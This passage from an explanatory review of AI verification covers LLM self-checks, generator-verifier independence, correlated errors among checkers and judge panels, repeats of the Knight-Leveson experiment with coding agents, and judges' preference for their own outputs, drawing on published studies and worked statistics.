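| ARC-Challenge | Phi-2 | 53% | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| ARC-Challenge | TinyLlama-1.1B | 28% | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ARC-Challenge | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 28% | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen-7B | 53% | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen-1.5B | 44% | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
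| TruthfulQA | Phi-2 | 47% | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| TruthfulQA | TinyLlama-1.1B | 27% | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| TruthfulQA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 40% | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

For Phi-2 and both Qwen models, the self-check was far better than the averaged score on the science questions. For the other two models, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Those two models' accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so they may have had little knowledge that a check could use.

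On the misconceptions, only Qwen-7B clearly improved on the averaged score. Phi-2's small improvement could be due to chance. Qwen-1.5B did worse with the default wording, but changing the prompt's opening sentence to present the task as an audit raised its AUC from 0.55 to 0.62, about level with the averaged score. TinyLlama and the DeepSeek model did clearly worse with both wordings. The DeepSeek model learned to reason at length before answering, so having to judge in a single token may have hurt its performance.

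The averaged score is easy to beat, though, since it was barely better than chance on the science questions. The summed score, which comes from the same pass, is a stronger baseline. On TruthfulQA it beat the self-check for all five models. On ARC-Challenge the self-check had the higher AUC for three of them, but this comparison is less direct, because the self-check judges the answers chosen by the averaged score, not those chosen by the summed score.

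A user who wants to keep only the safest answers can compare the methods as complete systems. The table gives error rates for Qwen-7B.

| Questions and share of answers kept | Averaged log-likelihood | Self-check | Summed log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, 80% | 36.9% | 27.1% | 23.5% |
| ARC-Challenge, 50% | 36.2% | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| TruthfulQA, 80% | 44.4% | 39.5% | 37.5% |
| TruthfulQA, 50% | 39.2% | 35.1% | 25.7% |

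The self-check helps most when the user keeps half of the answers to the science questions, and even then its error rate is less than three percentage points below that of the summed score. When the user keeps 80%, the self-check has the higher error rate even though it ranks answers better, which suggests that the summed score picked more right answers in the first place.

The self-check improved ranking but not calibration. On the science questions, Qwen-7B's calibration error rose from 0.17 with the averaged score to 0.24 with the self-check.

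Phalod compares the signals one at a time, which does not directly measure incremental information (what the verdict adds once the log-likelihoods are known). On ARC-Challenge, the verdicts of the three stronger models almost certainly carry information that the averaged score lacks, because they separate right from wrong much better on the same answers. The poor results on TruthfulQA do not prove that the verdicts add nothing there, since a weak signal can still add information to a stronger one. Reversing TinyLlama's verdicts would raise their AUC from 0.36 to 0.64, better than either log-likelihood, but as with Mason and Anand's models, a user would need labelled answers to know to reverse them.

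### How unchanged weights can catch their own errors

The self-checks so far gave the model little more than the question and its answer. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more elaborate second pass with far stronger models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The tasks were long office and programming jobs that end in a report, a spreadsheet or a code change. Each model made ten attempts at each task, then acted as verifier, with access to the source files and tools but not to reference answers. One copy of the model investigated claims on which the attempts differed, and another looked for errors in claims they shared. A third read both sets of findings, picked the best attempt and revised it.

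An appendix to the paper gives four reasons why a second pass can work with unchanged weights and illustrates them with the example of a report on a company's revenue. Two attempts give the revenue as 100 million, from a draft, and a third gives 120 million, from the final report. All three label the figure as US dollars, although the source is in euros.

A second pass can help for two reasons. First, the verifier can see that one attempt says 100 million and another says 120 million, so it has a specific question to check that it could not have found in any single attempt. Kadavath and colleagues used the same effect when they showed a model its other samples. Second, a verifier that does not have to write the report can concentrate on one claim. Neither adds evidence about the company, but both can make it easier to use what the model's weights and the attempts already contain.

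Targeted lookups do bring in evidence. The verifier opens the version history and finds that the final report replaced the draft. The generator could have looked this up too, but the fact was not in its answers. The remaining reason is stored procedures, which the paper calls skills. The answers agree on the wrong currency, so the verifier needs an instruction to compare units with the source. In the main experiment, people wrote these instructions, partly from failures on earlier tasks, so the instructions contain outside knowledge about how such work goes wrong.

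The table gives average scores over five benchmarks.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote over ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Judge that reads all ten and picks one | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Judge that compares pairs on separate criteria | 49.5 | 51.2 |
| Judge that reads all ten and can use files and tools | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, picking only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
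| VeriHarness, picking and revising | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| VeriHarness, picking and revising, without skills | 51.3 | 53.8 |
| Perfect choice among the ten | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Giving the simple judge access to files and tools added 2.1 points for Gemini and 1.0 for Claude. Comparing the attempts more carefully, without files, did about as well. Access to evidence is therefore not enough if the verifier doesn't know what to look up. Skills added 2.1 points to the full system for Gemini and 2.3 for Claude, and keeping the two investigations in separate contexts added 0.8 for each. Zhang and colleagues did not run the full system without the files, so it is uncertain how much lookups contributed to the total.

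Part of the gain comes from human-written skills, which the paper overlooks when it argues that with a fixed model, any gain must come from the model's own attempts and the task's files. Without these skills, the improvement over a single attempt falls from 6.2 to 4.1 points for Gemini and from 6.4 to 4.2 for Claude. In another experiment, Claude wrote its own skills after reading graders' comments on failed tasks, and these skills worked better on new tasks than the human-written ones. The comments were also information from outside the model, much like the labels used to train a verifier.

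Language models graded some of the benchmarks, and on one of them the grader was Claude Opus 4.8, which might favour work that Claude had revised. The spreadsheet benchmark avoids this problem by comparing each cell with a reference file. Scores on it still rose by 4.9 points for Gemini and 4.2 for Claude, so grader bias does not explain all of the improvement.

Most of the benefit came from tasks on which the attempts disagreed. In Claude's attempts at a benchmark of banking, law and consulting tasks, the most common value for a disputed claim was right only 47% of the time, but at least one attempt had the right value 74% of the time. A user who saw the disagreement would already know something was in doubt, and the verifier contributed by working out which version was right. Picking an attempt with VeriHarness raised the score by 6.1 points on tasks where the attempts disagreed and by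 0.6 on tasks where all ten agreed.

Of the values shared by all ten attempts, 34% were wrong. The copy that challenged shared claims never rejected a correct one, but it left many shared errors in place. In about 70% of those cases, it had checked a correct intermediate result, while the mistake was in a later step. The skills Claude wrote for itself include a related warning that the verifier should not count it as confirmation when it repeats a calculation and gets the same value as the ten attempts.

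## What independence between generator and verifier means

Engineers who build critical software have long required an independent check, and they define independence by who does the checking, who directs it and who pays for it. But the reliability of an accepted answer depends on whether the checker tends to accept wrong answers that the generator produces and other checkers also accept. Separate staff and budgets may reduce that tendency, but they don't guarantee that they will.

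### Independent organisations and independent errors

The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* divides independence into three kinds. Technical independence means the checkers took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. Managerial independence means a separate organisation decides what to examine, how and when. Financial independence means a separate organisation controls the budget, so the developers cannot end an unwelcome investigation by diverting its funds.

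IEEE 1012, the verification standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, uses the same three kinds of independence. The 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005) describes an arrangement that compromises all three, in which the checking team attends the developers' own reviews, has no mandate to run independent tests and depends on the development group for its staff. A newer edition (IEEE, 2025) covers hardware and whole systems as well as software.

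Statistical independence is a property of the errors. Two verdicts are conditionally independent, given the truth, if knowing one of them doesn't help to predict the other once you know whether the answer is correct. For wrong answers, this means that

P(both accept | wrong) = P(first accepts | wrong) × P(second accepts | wrong)

and the same rule holds for correct answers.

The condition "given the truth" matters because good verifiers agree with each other just by being right. The invented verifier from earlier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones from a generator that is right 60% of the time. If a second verifier has the same rates and the two verdicts are conditionally independent, the verdicts still have a correlation of 0.39, because both verifiers tend to accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't prove that two verifiers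 share their mistakes.

Organisational independence does not guarantee statistical independence. Suppose one company writes software with a language model and hires another company to check it, and the second company uses the same model. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) argues that the two companies can meet the standard in all three respects and still miss the same errors. The National Academies' definition is a little stricter than this argument suggests, because it treats shared tools as a risk and asks the checkers to run extra tests on them in case a common tool hides errors. That would cover a shared model, but two different models trained on much of the same text would count as separate tools.

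In the 2004 standard, IEEE also assumes that separate sources rarely make the same mistake. When the original documents for a piece of software are missing, one option it suggests is to write a second version and compare the results. An error in the new version could mask a similar error in the old one, but IEEE says the likelihood of this "should be small or unlikely" when the sources are independent.

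In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the experiment. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, working without communicating with one another, wrote programs from the same specification for a simplified missile-defence system that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs, and several programs failed on the same input significantly more often than independent failures would explain. Different programmers had made errors in the same geometric calculations, which were easy to get wrong.

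Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had given a mathematical account of this effect, which Ghanem applies to a generator and its checker. For a given question x, let b(x) be the probability that the generator gives a wrong answer and t(x) the probability that the checker accepts a wrong answer to it. Even if the two are independent on each single question, the share of all answers that are wrong and get through is

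E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E is the average over questions. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when the questions that are hard for the generator also tend to be hard for the checker.

Suppose the generator is wrong 10% of the time on the easier half of the questions and 70% on the harder half, as in the earlier example. Suppose the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers to the easier questions and 50% of wrong answers to the harder ones. The averages are 40% and 30%, so multiplying them predicts that 120 wrong answers in 1,000 will get through. The true number is 180, of which 175 are answers to the harder questions. If the checker accepts 90% of correct answers, precision is 75.0%, compared with the 81.8% the averages predict. This can happen even if the generator and the checker share no weights or training data.

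The discrepancy depends on how the user measured the false positive rate (FPR). The FPR would be 30% on a test set with one wrong answer to each question, but 45% (180 out of 400) on the generator's own wrong answers. Ghanem calls the second rate divided by the first the coincident-failure ratio, which is 1.5 here and would be 1 if the errors were independent. Gemma accepts its own wrong answers more often than substituted ones, which is some evidence of a ratio above 1. A user who measures the FPR on the generator's own errors has already accounted for this dependence and can use the rate directly in Bayes' rule.

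### False agreement between two checkers

A second checker raises the same problem, since it may accept the wrong answers that the first accepted. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) call this false agreement in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* and derive its probability from three numbers.

Consider only wrong answers. Let E₁ be 1 if the first checker accepts a wrong answer and 0 if it rejects it, and define E₂ in the same way for the second checker. Their averages, p₁ and p₂, are the two FPRs. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both accept, so its average is the false-agreement rate, FA. By the definition of covariance,

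Cov(E₁, E₂) = FA − p₁p₂

A variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and rearranging gives

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

The two error rates also limit how large or small the overlap can be:

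max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

Two checkers cannot both accept wrong claims more often than the stricter one does alone. They must share some errors only when their individual rates of accepting wrong claims add up to more than 100%. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of error rates of 10% and 5%. If the errors were independent, both checkers would accept 0.5% of wrong claims, but they could both accept as many as 5%. Even then the correlation would be only 0.69, because checkers with different error rates cannot make exactly the same mistakes. A moderate correlation can therefore mean that the checker with the higher error rate catches none of the other's errors.

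Suppose the user of the invented verifier now accepts an answer only if a second checker with the same rates also accepts it. In the first two rows below, the checkers are independent on correct answers, so both accept 81% of them, or 486 out of 600. In the last row, the checkers always give the same verdict.

| Relation between the verdicts | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
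|---|---|---|---|
| Independent on wrong answers | 486 | 36 | 93.1% |
| Correlation of 0.36 on wrong answers | 486 | 66 | 88.0% |
| Always identical | 540 | 120 | 81.8% |

The figure of 0.36 is the average correlation between the errors of 21 language-model judges in *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026). It was measured over all items rather than only wrong answers, so it is only a rough guide. At that correlation, the second checker still raises precision by 6.2 percentage points, a little over half of the 11.3 points that an independent one would add.

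Adding a second checker can also reduce precision below the 81.8% of a single checker. This happens when the two checkers are independent on correct answers but their correlation on wrong answers exceeds about 0.86, because the second checker then rejects many correct answers and very few of the wrong ones that the first accepted.

Choosing a checker only for its low correlation may do little to reduce false agreement. If both checkers have an FPR of 30%, reducing their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers false agreement from 16.6% to 14.5% of wrong answers. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and reducing the second checker's FPR to 20% lowers false agreement from 16.6% to 12.6%. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 open models judging whether claims were true. They compared the models' yes-or-no verdicts with probes that read the same models' activations, and set both to accept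 the same share of claims. Pairs of verdicts falsely agreed on 13.3% of false claims, and pairs of probes on 9.1%. The overlap expected by chance was 9.3% for verdicts and 5.4% for probes, while the part due to correlation was nearly the same, at 4.0% and 3.7%. The probes did better because each made fewer errors, even though their errors were at least as correlated as those of the verdicts.

Measuring false agreement normally requires labels, but contradictions can reveal some of it without them. Gorbett and colleagues gave the models pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. On three of the datasets, the typical share of jointly accepted claims that were false ranged from 8% to 37%, and the lower bound calculated from contradictions alone ranged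 from 2% to 11%. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. A checker that learns to be consistent may therefore contradict itself less without making fewer errors.

### Why more checkers may not help

With independent errors, a user could reach any precision by adding checkers and requiring all of them to accept. Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, shows how a shared blind spot prevents this. Let α be the share of answers that are wrong, and c the share of those wrong answers that no checker of a given kind can detect. Each checker independently catches a share s of the others. After m checkers, the share of all answers that are wrong and still get through is

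α · [c + (1 − c)(1 − s)^m]

Adding more checkers shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change α · c. To get below α · c, the user needs a checker without that blind spot, which could come from new evidence, different training data or a formal test.

Gutiérrez's formula reproduces the example above, with an FPR of 30% and a correlation of 0.36, if the checkers share a blind spot covering 13.4% of wrong answers and each accepts 19.2% of the rest. The table extends the example to more checkers, again assuming that their verdicts on correct answers are independent.

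| Checkers that must all accept | Correct answers accepted | Precision, independent errors | Precision, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540 | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| 2 | 486 | 93.1% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 437 | 97.6% | 88.7% |
| 4 | 394 | 99.2% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 354 | 99.7% | 86.9% |

With the blind spot, the third checker raises precision by less than one point, and the fourth lowers it. About 53 wrong answers pass no matter how many checkers are used, while each added checker rejects another tenth of the remaining correct answers.

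### The jury theorem and effective votes

Checkers' verdicts can be combined by requiring every checker to accept or by taking a majority vote. The Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785, applies to majority votes between two options when the voters are independent and each is right with the same probability. If that probability is above 50%, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the jury grows. If it is below 50%, the majority's chance of being right falls toward zero. For example, when each voter is right 67.5% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 75% of the time and a majority vote of nine is right 87% of the time.

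Correlated voters gain less from numbers. Suppose k judges have equally variable errors and every pair has the same error correlation, φ. The variance of their average error is then 1 + (k − 1)φ times what it would be if they were independent. Dividing k by that factor gives the number of independent judges whose average would vary equally, or the effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

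The effective number of votes equals k when φ = 0 and 1 when φ = 1. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/φ, so a panel of judges with an average correlation of 0.4 can't provide more than 2.5 effective votes, however large it is.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the MNLI and SNLI datasets, the models judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. On MNLI, the average error correlation was 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two responses.

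Kohli measured how often each judge confused one label with another at three levels of difficulty. Kohli then estimated what independent voting would achieve by simulating judges who had those error rates but were otherwise independent.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Predicted for independent votes | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
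| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

The panel fell 6.8 to 22.0 points short of independent voting. It matched the best single judge on MNLI and did worse on the other three datasets. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped. The best of the stable methods closed about a tenth of the shortfall on AlphaNLI, and less on the other datasets.

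Some of these comparisons put the panel at a disadvantage. Kohli chose the best judge using the same labels used for scoring, and a user without labels might have picked a worse one. The simulation also measures difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed. Shared errors on items that people find easy but models find hard therefore count as dependence between the judges, although Eckhardt and Lee would attribute them to shared difficulty. The distinction matters little to someone relying on the panel, because the judges fail together in either case.

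Ambiguous labels cannot explain most of the effect, although judges who all reject a doubtful reference answer would appear to share an error. On the MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel still provided only 2.67 effective votes, and RewardBench has fixed reference answers. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the number of effective votes on MNLI to 1.94.

The panel's agreement was still informative. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. On the other items, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. A user who needed only the safest third of the labels would have had a much lower error rate with the unanimous ones than with all the labels from the best judge, which was wrong on 28% of items.

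Scarinci and colleagues found a panel that did beat its members. They combined seven models with three prompts each and had all 21 judges check statements about products, such as whether a description supports "silver" as the colour. The correlation of 0.36 gives about 2.6 effective votes, close to Kohli's figures, yet no single judge was more accurate than the majority vote. However, the comparison favours the panel because its votes helped determine the reference labels. In 89% of cases, the majority agreed with the label assigned by the researchers' data generator, and the researchers adopted that label without human review, so a judge that disagreed was marked wrong even if it was right. These labels are mostly sound, since an expert who reviewed 400 of them overturned 12, and none of the 100 on which all 21 judges had agreed.

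Effective votes measure how much the judges' errors overlap, but they do not determine the panel's accuracy. In Kohli's table, RewardBench had the fewest effective votes and the highest panel accuracy, because each judge made fewer mistakes on it.

### When a check helps without adding effective votes

An average over all items can also hide the benefit of a check that helps on only some of them. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven language models judge 3,241 programs written by other models, then replaced one randomly chosen judge with the result of running a fifth of each program's tests. The full set of tests determined whether a program was correct.

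The replacement left effective votes almost unchanged, at 2.57 compared with 2.61, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy rose from 82.44% to 84.26%. The whole improvement came from the 16.2% of programs on which the judges had split 4–3, because changing one vote cannot reverse a larger majority. Accuracy on those programs rose by 11.2 percentage points.

One of these programs counted the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. For n ≥ 2, it used the formula 18 × 10^(n−2), which is correct. Four of the seven judges rejected the program, one of them after making a mistake in its own derivation. The program passed the tests, which reversed the verdict.

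On the close votes, the panel was right 62.1% of the time and the tests 81.7%, a difference of 19.6 points. Replacing a random judge captured only part of this difference because the outcome can change only if the replaced judge is one of the four in the majority. The chance of that is four in seven, so the expected gain on close votes is 11.2 points. When Shu always replaced a judge in the majority, the tests decided every close vote and overall accuracy rose to 85.62%.

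Shu's control experiment is evidence against crediting the improvement to the independence of the tests. Shu simulated signals with the same overall accuracy as the tests, but with errors spread at random over the programs. These signals improved accuracy on close votes by 14.6 points on average, more than the real tests did. The tests therefore shared some of the judges' difficulty with hard programs, and helped because they were still much more accurate than a divided panel. They also erred in a different direction. A partial set of tests can miss a fault but cannot reject a program that passes the full set, while the judges wrongly rejected a third of the correct programs on close votes.

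The panel was a weak starting point. Since 80.4% of the programs were correct, accepting all of them would have been nearly as accurate as the panel, which scored 82.44%. The best single judge reached 87.16% and the tests alone reached 87.60%, both better than any combination that included the panel.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five agent systems and asked each model to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 preliminary tests. The researchers then ran all 48 programs on the same million random inputs and counted any difference from their reference program as a failure.

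Two or more programs failed on the same input for 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the faults were in two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. When the points lie almost in a straight line, the first circle can be far larger than the second, whose diameter is the distance between the outer points. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

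Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and counted a failure whenever at least two programs in a group failed on the same input. The average fell from 387 failures per million inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and the share with no failures rose from 56% to 68%.

One bad program accounts for much of that fall in the average. It failed 10,469 times, which is more than half of all failures, while the other 47 programs averaged only about 173. Voting protected users from it because the other two programs in a group usually outvoted it. At the 95th percentile, failures fell only from 429 to 419.

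The shared mistake explains why. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each. If all 18 failed on the same 419 inputs, every group of three containing at least two of them would fail on those inputs too. That would be 5,406 of the 17,296 groups, so the average across all groups would be 130.96 failures, almost exactly what Ron and colleagues report. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been about 0.3, because the 115 expected coincidences, spread over 1,128 pairs of programs, come to about 0.1 per pair, and a group of three contains three pairs.

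Ghanem describes a second study from 2026, in which Nogueira and colleagues had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Majority votes among five programs achieved less than half of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and the improvement depended heavily on which models the researchers combined. Correlated checks can therefore still be useful, because they remove the errors they do not share. A user has to measure the benefit on labelled cases, since the number of checkers is a poor predictor of it.

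## Whether a different model makes a better checker

A user without labelled cases may pick a checker from another developer and hope that it makes different mistakes. Two studies seem to conflict on how much this helps. Lu and colleagues found that models were more useful for checking other families' answers than their own. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families hardly reduced the number of false claims that both accept. The two studies measured different things, and neither fully separates the effect of a checker's difference from the effect of its capability.

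### A model's own answers, its family's and other families'

In their main comparison, Lu and colleagues had 21 models judge solutions to problems in maths, logic, science and general knowledge. Each model judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families. The paper plots the gains as trends and gives no table of values, so their order is clearer than the size of the differences between them.

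| Whose solutions the verifier judges | False positive rate (FPR) as the verifier's own problem-solving improves | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | Rises | Smallest, and no larger for better problem-solvers |
| Its family's | Rises | Slightly larger for better problem-solvers |
| Other families' | Falls slightly | Largest |

The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, while the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gained a little. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 and DeepSeek already check themselves while answering. They found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the other two families. But a model can write "wait" without re-examining anything, and four families that differ in many other ways are too few to establish why the gains differed.

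The explanation is still plausible, because the mistakes left after a check are the ones it missed, and the same check is likely to miss many of them again. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 answers wrong, and its own check always accepts 100 of these mistakes and catches 90% of the other 300. A single check then accepts 130 of the 400, an FPR of 32.5%. If the model runs this check while answering and repairs every mistake it catches, only 130 wrong answers remain. A second run of the check accepts 103 of them, an FPR of 79%. A model that tends to miss different mistakes could still catch many of the 100 that the first model always accepts.

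Lu and colleagues also measured how similar 12 models' solutions were by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each solution's content. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers, both within and across families. Across families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose, but within families the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

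Part of the advantage of cross-family checking may come from the generators rather than the verifiers. A strong model judges an accurate generator when it checks itself, but the other families it checks include much weaker models. In the earlier example, the same verifier gained 21.8 percentage points with a generator that was right 60% of the time and only 6.4 with one that was right 90% of the time. *Variation in Verification* (2025) also found that verifiers reject a smaller share of wrong answers when the generator is stronger. A strong model would therefore look worse at checking itself even if it treated its own mistakes the same as other models' mistakes.

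The same problem affects Lu and colleagues' finding about training models to reason. This training reduced the Qwen models' gains from self-checks and increased their gains from checking other families. But it also made them more accurate generators, which left less for self-checks to improve. When they checked other families, the answers came from much the same set of generators as before, and the trained models were better at verifying them.

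The four families were also less distinct than they appear, because three of them descend from Qwen. The DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its R1 model. In the similarity analysis, 54 of the 108 cross-family pairs match models from two of these three families. We can't tell from the averages whether the benefit came mainly from pairing Qwen's descendants with Llama or also appeared when they were paired with each other.

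Using a verifier from a different model family helped most in maths and logic. Gains were smaller on questions of science, commonsense and general knowledge, because a verifier generally needs the same knowledge to check an answer as to produce it.

### Preference for a model's own outputs

Comparing how several judges rank the same answer helps separate a judge's preference for its own answers from differences in answer quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Every model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges ranked it. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by amounts from 0.32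 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hiding the models' names did not reduce the preference. On the 200 questions that Ansari and colleagues tested both ways, it was 1.15 places with the names visible and 1.24 with them hidden. The judges therefore seem to respond to something in the text, such as its style or the kind of evidence it uses. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges favoured text that they found more predictable, and a model's own text tends to be predictable to it.

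Switching to another model from the same family removes little of this preference. Judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues say that this average cannot separate a preference for the judge's own answer from a preference for its sibling's, but combining it with the first average gives a rough separation. Let a be the advantage that a judge gives its own answer and s the advantage it gives its sibling's, both relative to the six judges from other families. The sibling is one of the seven other judges in the first average, so

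a − s/7 = 1.22 and (a + s)/2 = 1.27

The solution is about 1.4 places for a judge's own answer and 1.2 for its sibling's.

A judge that prefers its own answers may be right to do so. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also tended to put them first. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that the usual measure of self-preference, the difference between a judge's scores for its own answers and for others', reflects both bias and the quality of the answers. The paper instead compares the judge's score for its own answer with a trusted reference judgement. Ansari and colleagues control for quality by comparing judges on the same answer, but their review by doctors is incomplete, so nobody yet knows who is right when a judge disagrees with the rest of the panel.

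*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' verdicts with models' accuracy on questions with known answers. Nine judges decided whether 39 models' written answers were correct, without seeing the solutions. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the judges, accepted 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%). If each model was as accurate in its written answers as on multiple choice, the judge must have accepted at least 51% of the smaller Qwen model's wrong answers and at least 33% of the Llama model's, even if it accepted every correct one.

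The favouritism extended beyond families to any model that behaved like the judge. Goel and colleagues measured similarity by how often two models choose the same option, corrected for the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on 81.3% of them if their errors were independent, almost always because both are right. If they agree on 90% instead, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or 0.46. The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

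Goel and colleagues measured the correlation between a judge's similarity to the model it judged and the score it gave, controlling for the judged model's accuracy. The correlation was 0.60 to 0.65 for judges with up to 27 billion parameters and 0.35 to 0.45 for judges with 32 billion or more, and it was statistically significant for all nine judges. This is better evidence that similarity itself matters than the trend Lu and colleagues found, although it is still a correlation.

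### Shared errors on claims that neither model wrote

Gorbett and colleagues removed the generator from the experiment by having fifteen open models judge fixed claims from five datasets. The models came from five families and had between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. The researchers measured false agreement between pairs of models.

Gorbett and colleagues used two kinds of probe to compare families. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and a logistic probe is a classifier fitted to the same activations.

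| Probe and pairs compared | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean, all pairs | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic, all pairs | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |
| Mass-mean, three largest families | 0.36 | 0.30 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic, three largest families | 0.42 | 0.38 | 8.4% | 8.4% |

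The last two rows correct for an imbalance by excluding two families that had only one model each. Those models appeared only in cross-family pairs and were less accurate than average. Without them, the difference in correlation shrinks but remains statistically significant. It is no longer significant when the two models in a pair must also be similar in size, though only 72 comparisons are left.

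Lower correlation had little effect because about half of false agreement was the overlap expected by chance, which changing families does not reduce. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, than between same-family and cross-family pairs, so the models' developers are a poor guide to choosing a pair.

Fewer errors also explained the probes' advantage over the models' written verdicts, since the probes' errors were slightly more correlated (0.28 compared with 0.25).

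Even without labels, a user can find a minimum for how often two checkers both accept a false claim by counting the pairs of opposite claims in which both checkers accept both claims. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two checkers both accept the false claim in ten of 100 pairs, and in six of those ten they also both accept the true claim. The user sees six contradictions and knows that false agreement is at least 6%. The actual rate is 10%, because in the other four pairs both checkers accept the false claim and reject the true one.

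No method that uses only these verdicts can guarantee a higher minimum. The verdicts would be the same if the other claim in each of the four remaining pairs were the true one, and both checkers would then be right. After Gorbett and colleagues adjusted for the models' tendency to answer yes, the contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false agreement between written verdicts, depending on the dataset. For probes, the range was 5% to 77%.

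### How far the two results conflict

Gorbett and colleagues compare two models, neither of which wrote the claims. If models tend to accept mistakes that resemble their own output, this experiment is unlikely to show it, but the tendency would raise the FPR in Lu and colleagues' self-checks. Gorbett and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model judges another's answers, but they do not test that case.

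Lu and colleagues found the largest difference between self-checks and checks by models from other families. Gorbett and colleagues always pair two different models, so they have no self-checks. Their comparison corresponds to the one between same-family and cross-family checks, where the difference was smaller in Lu and colleagues' study too.

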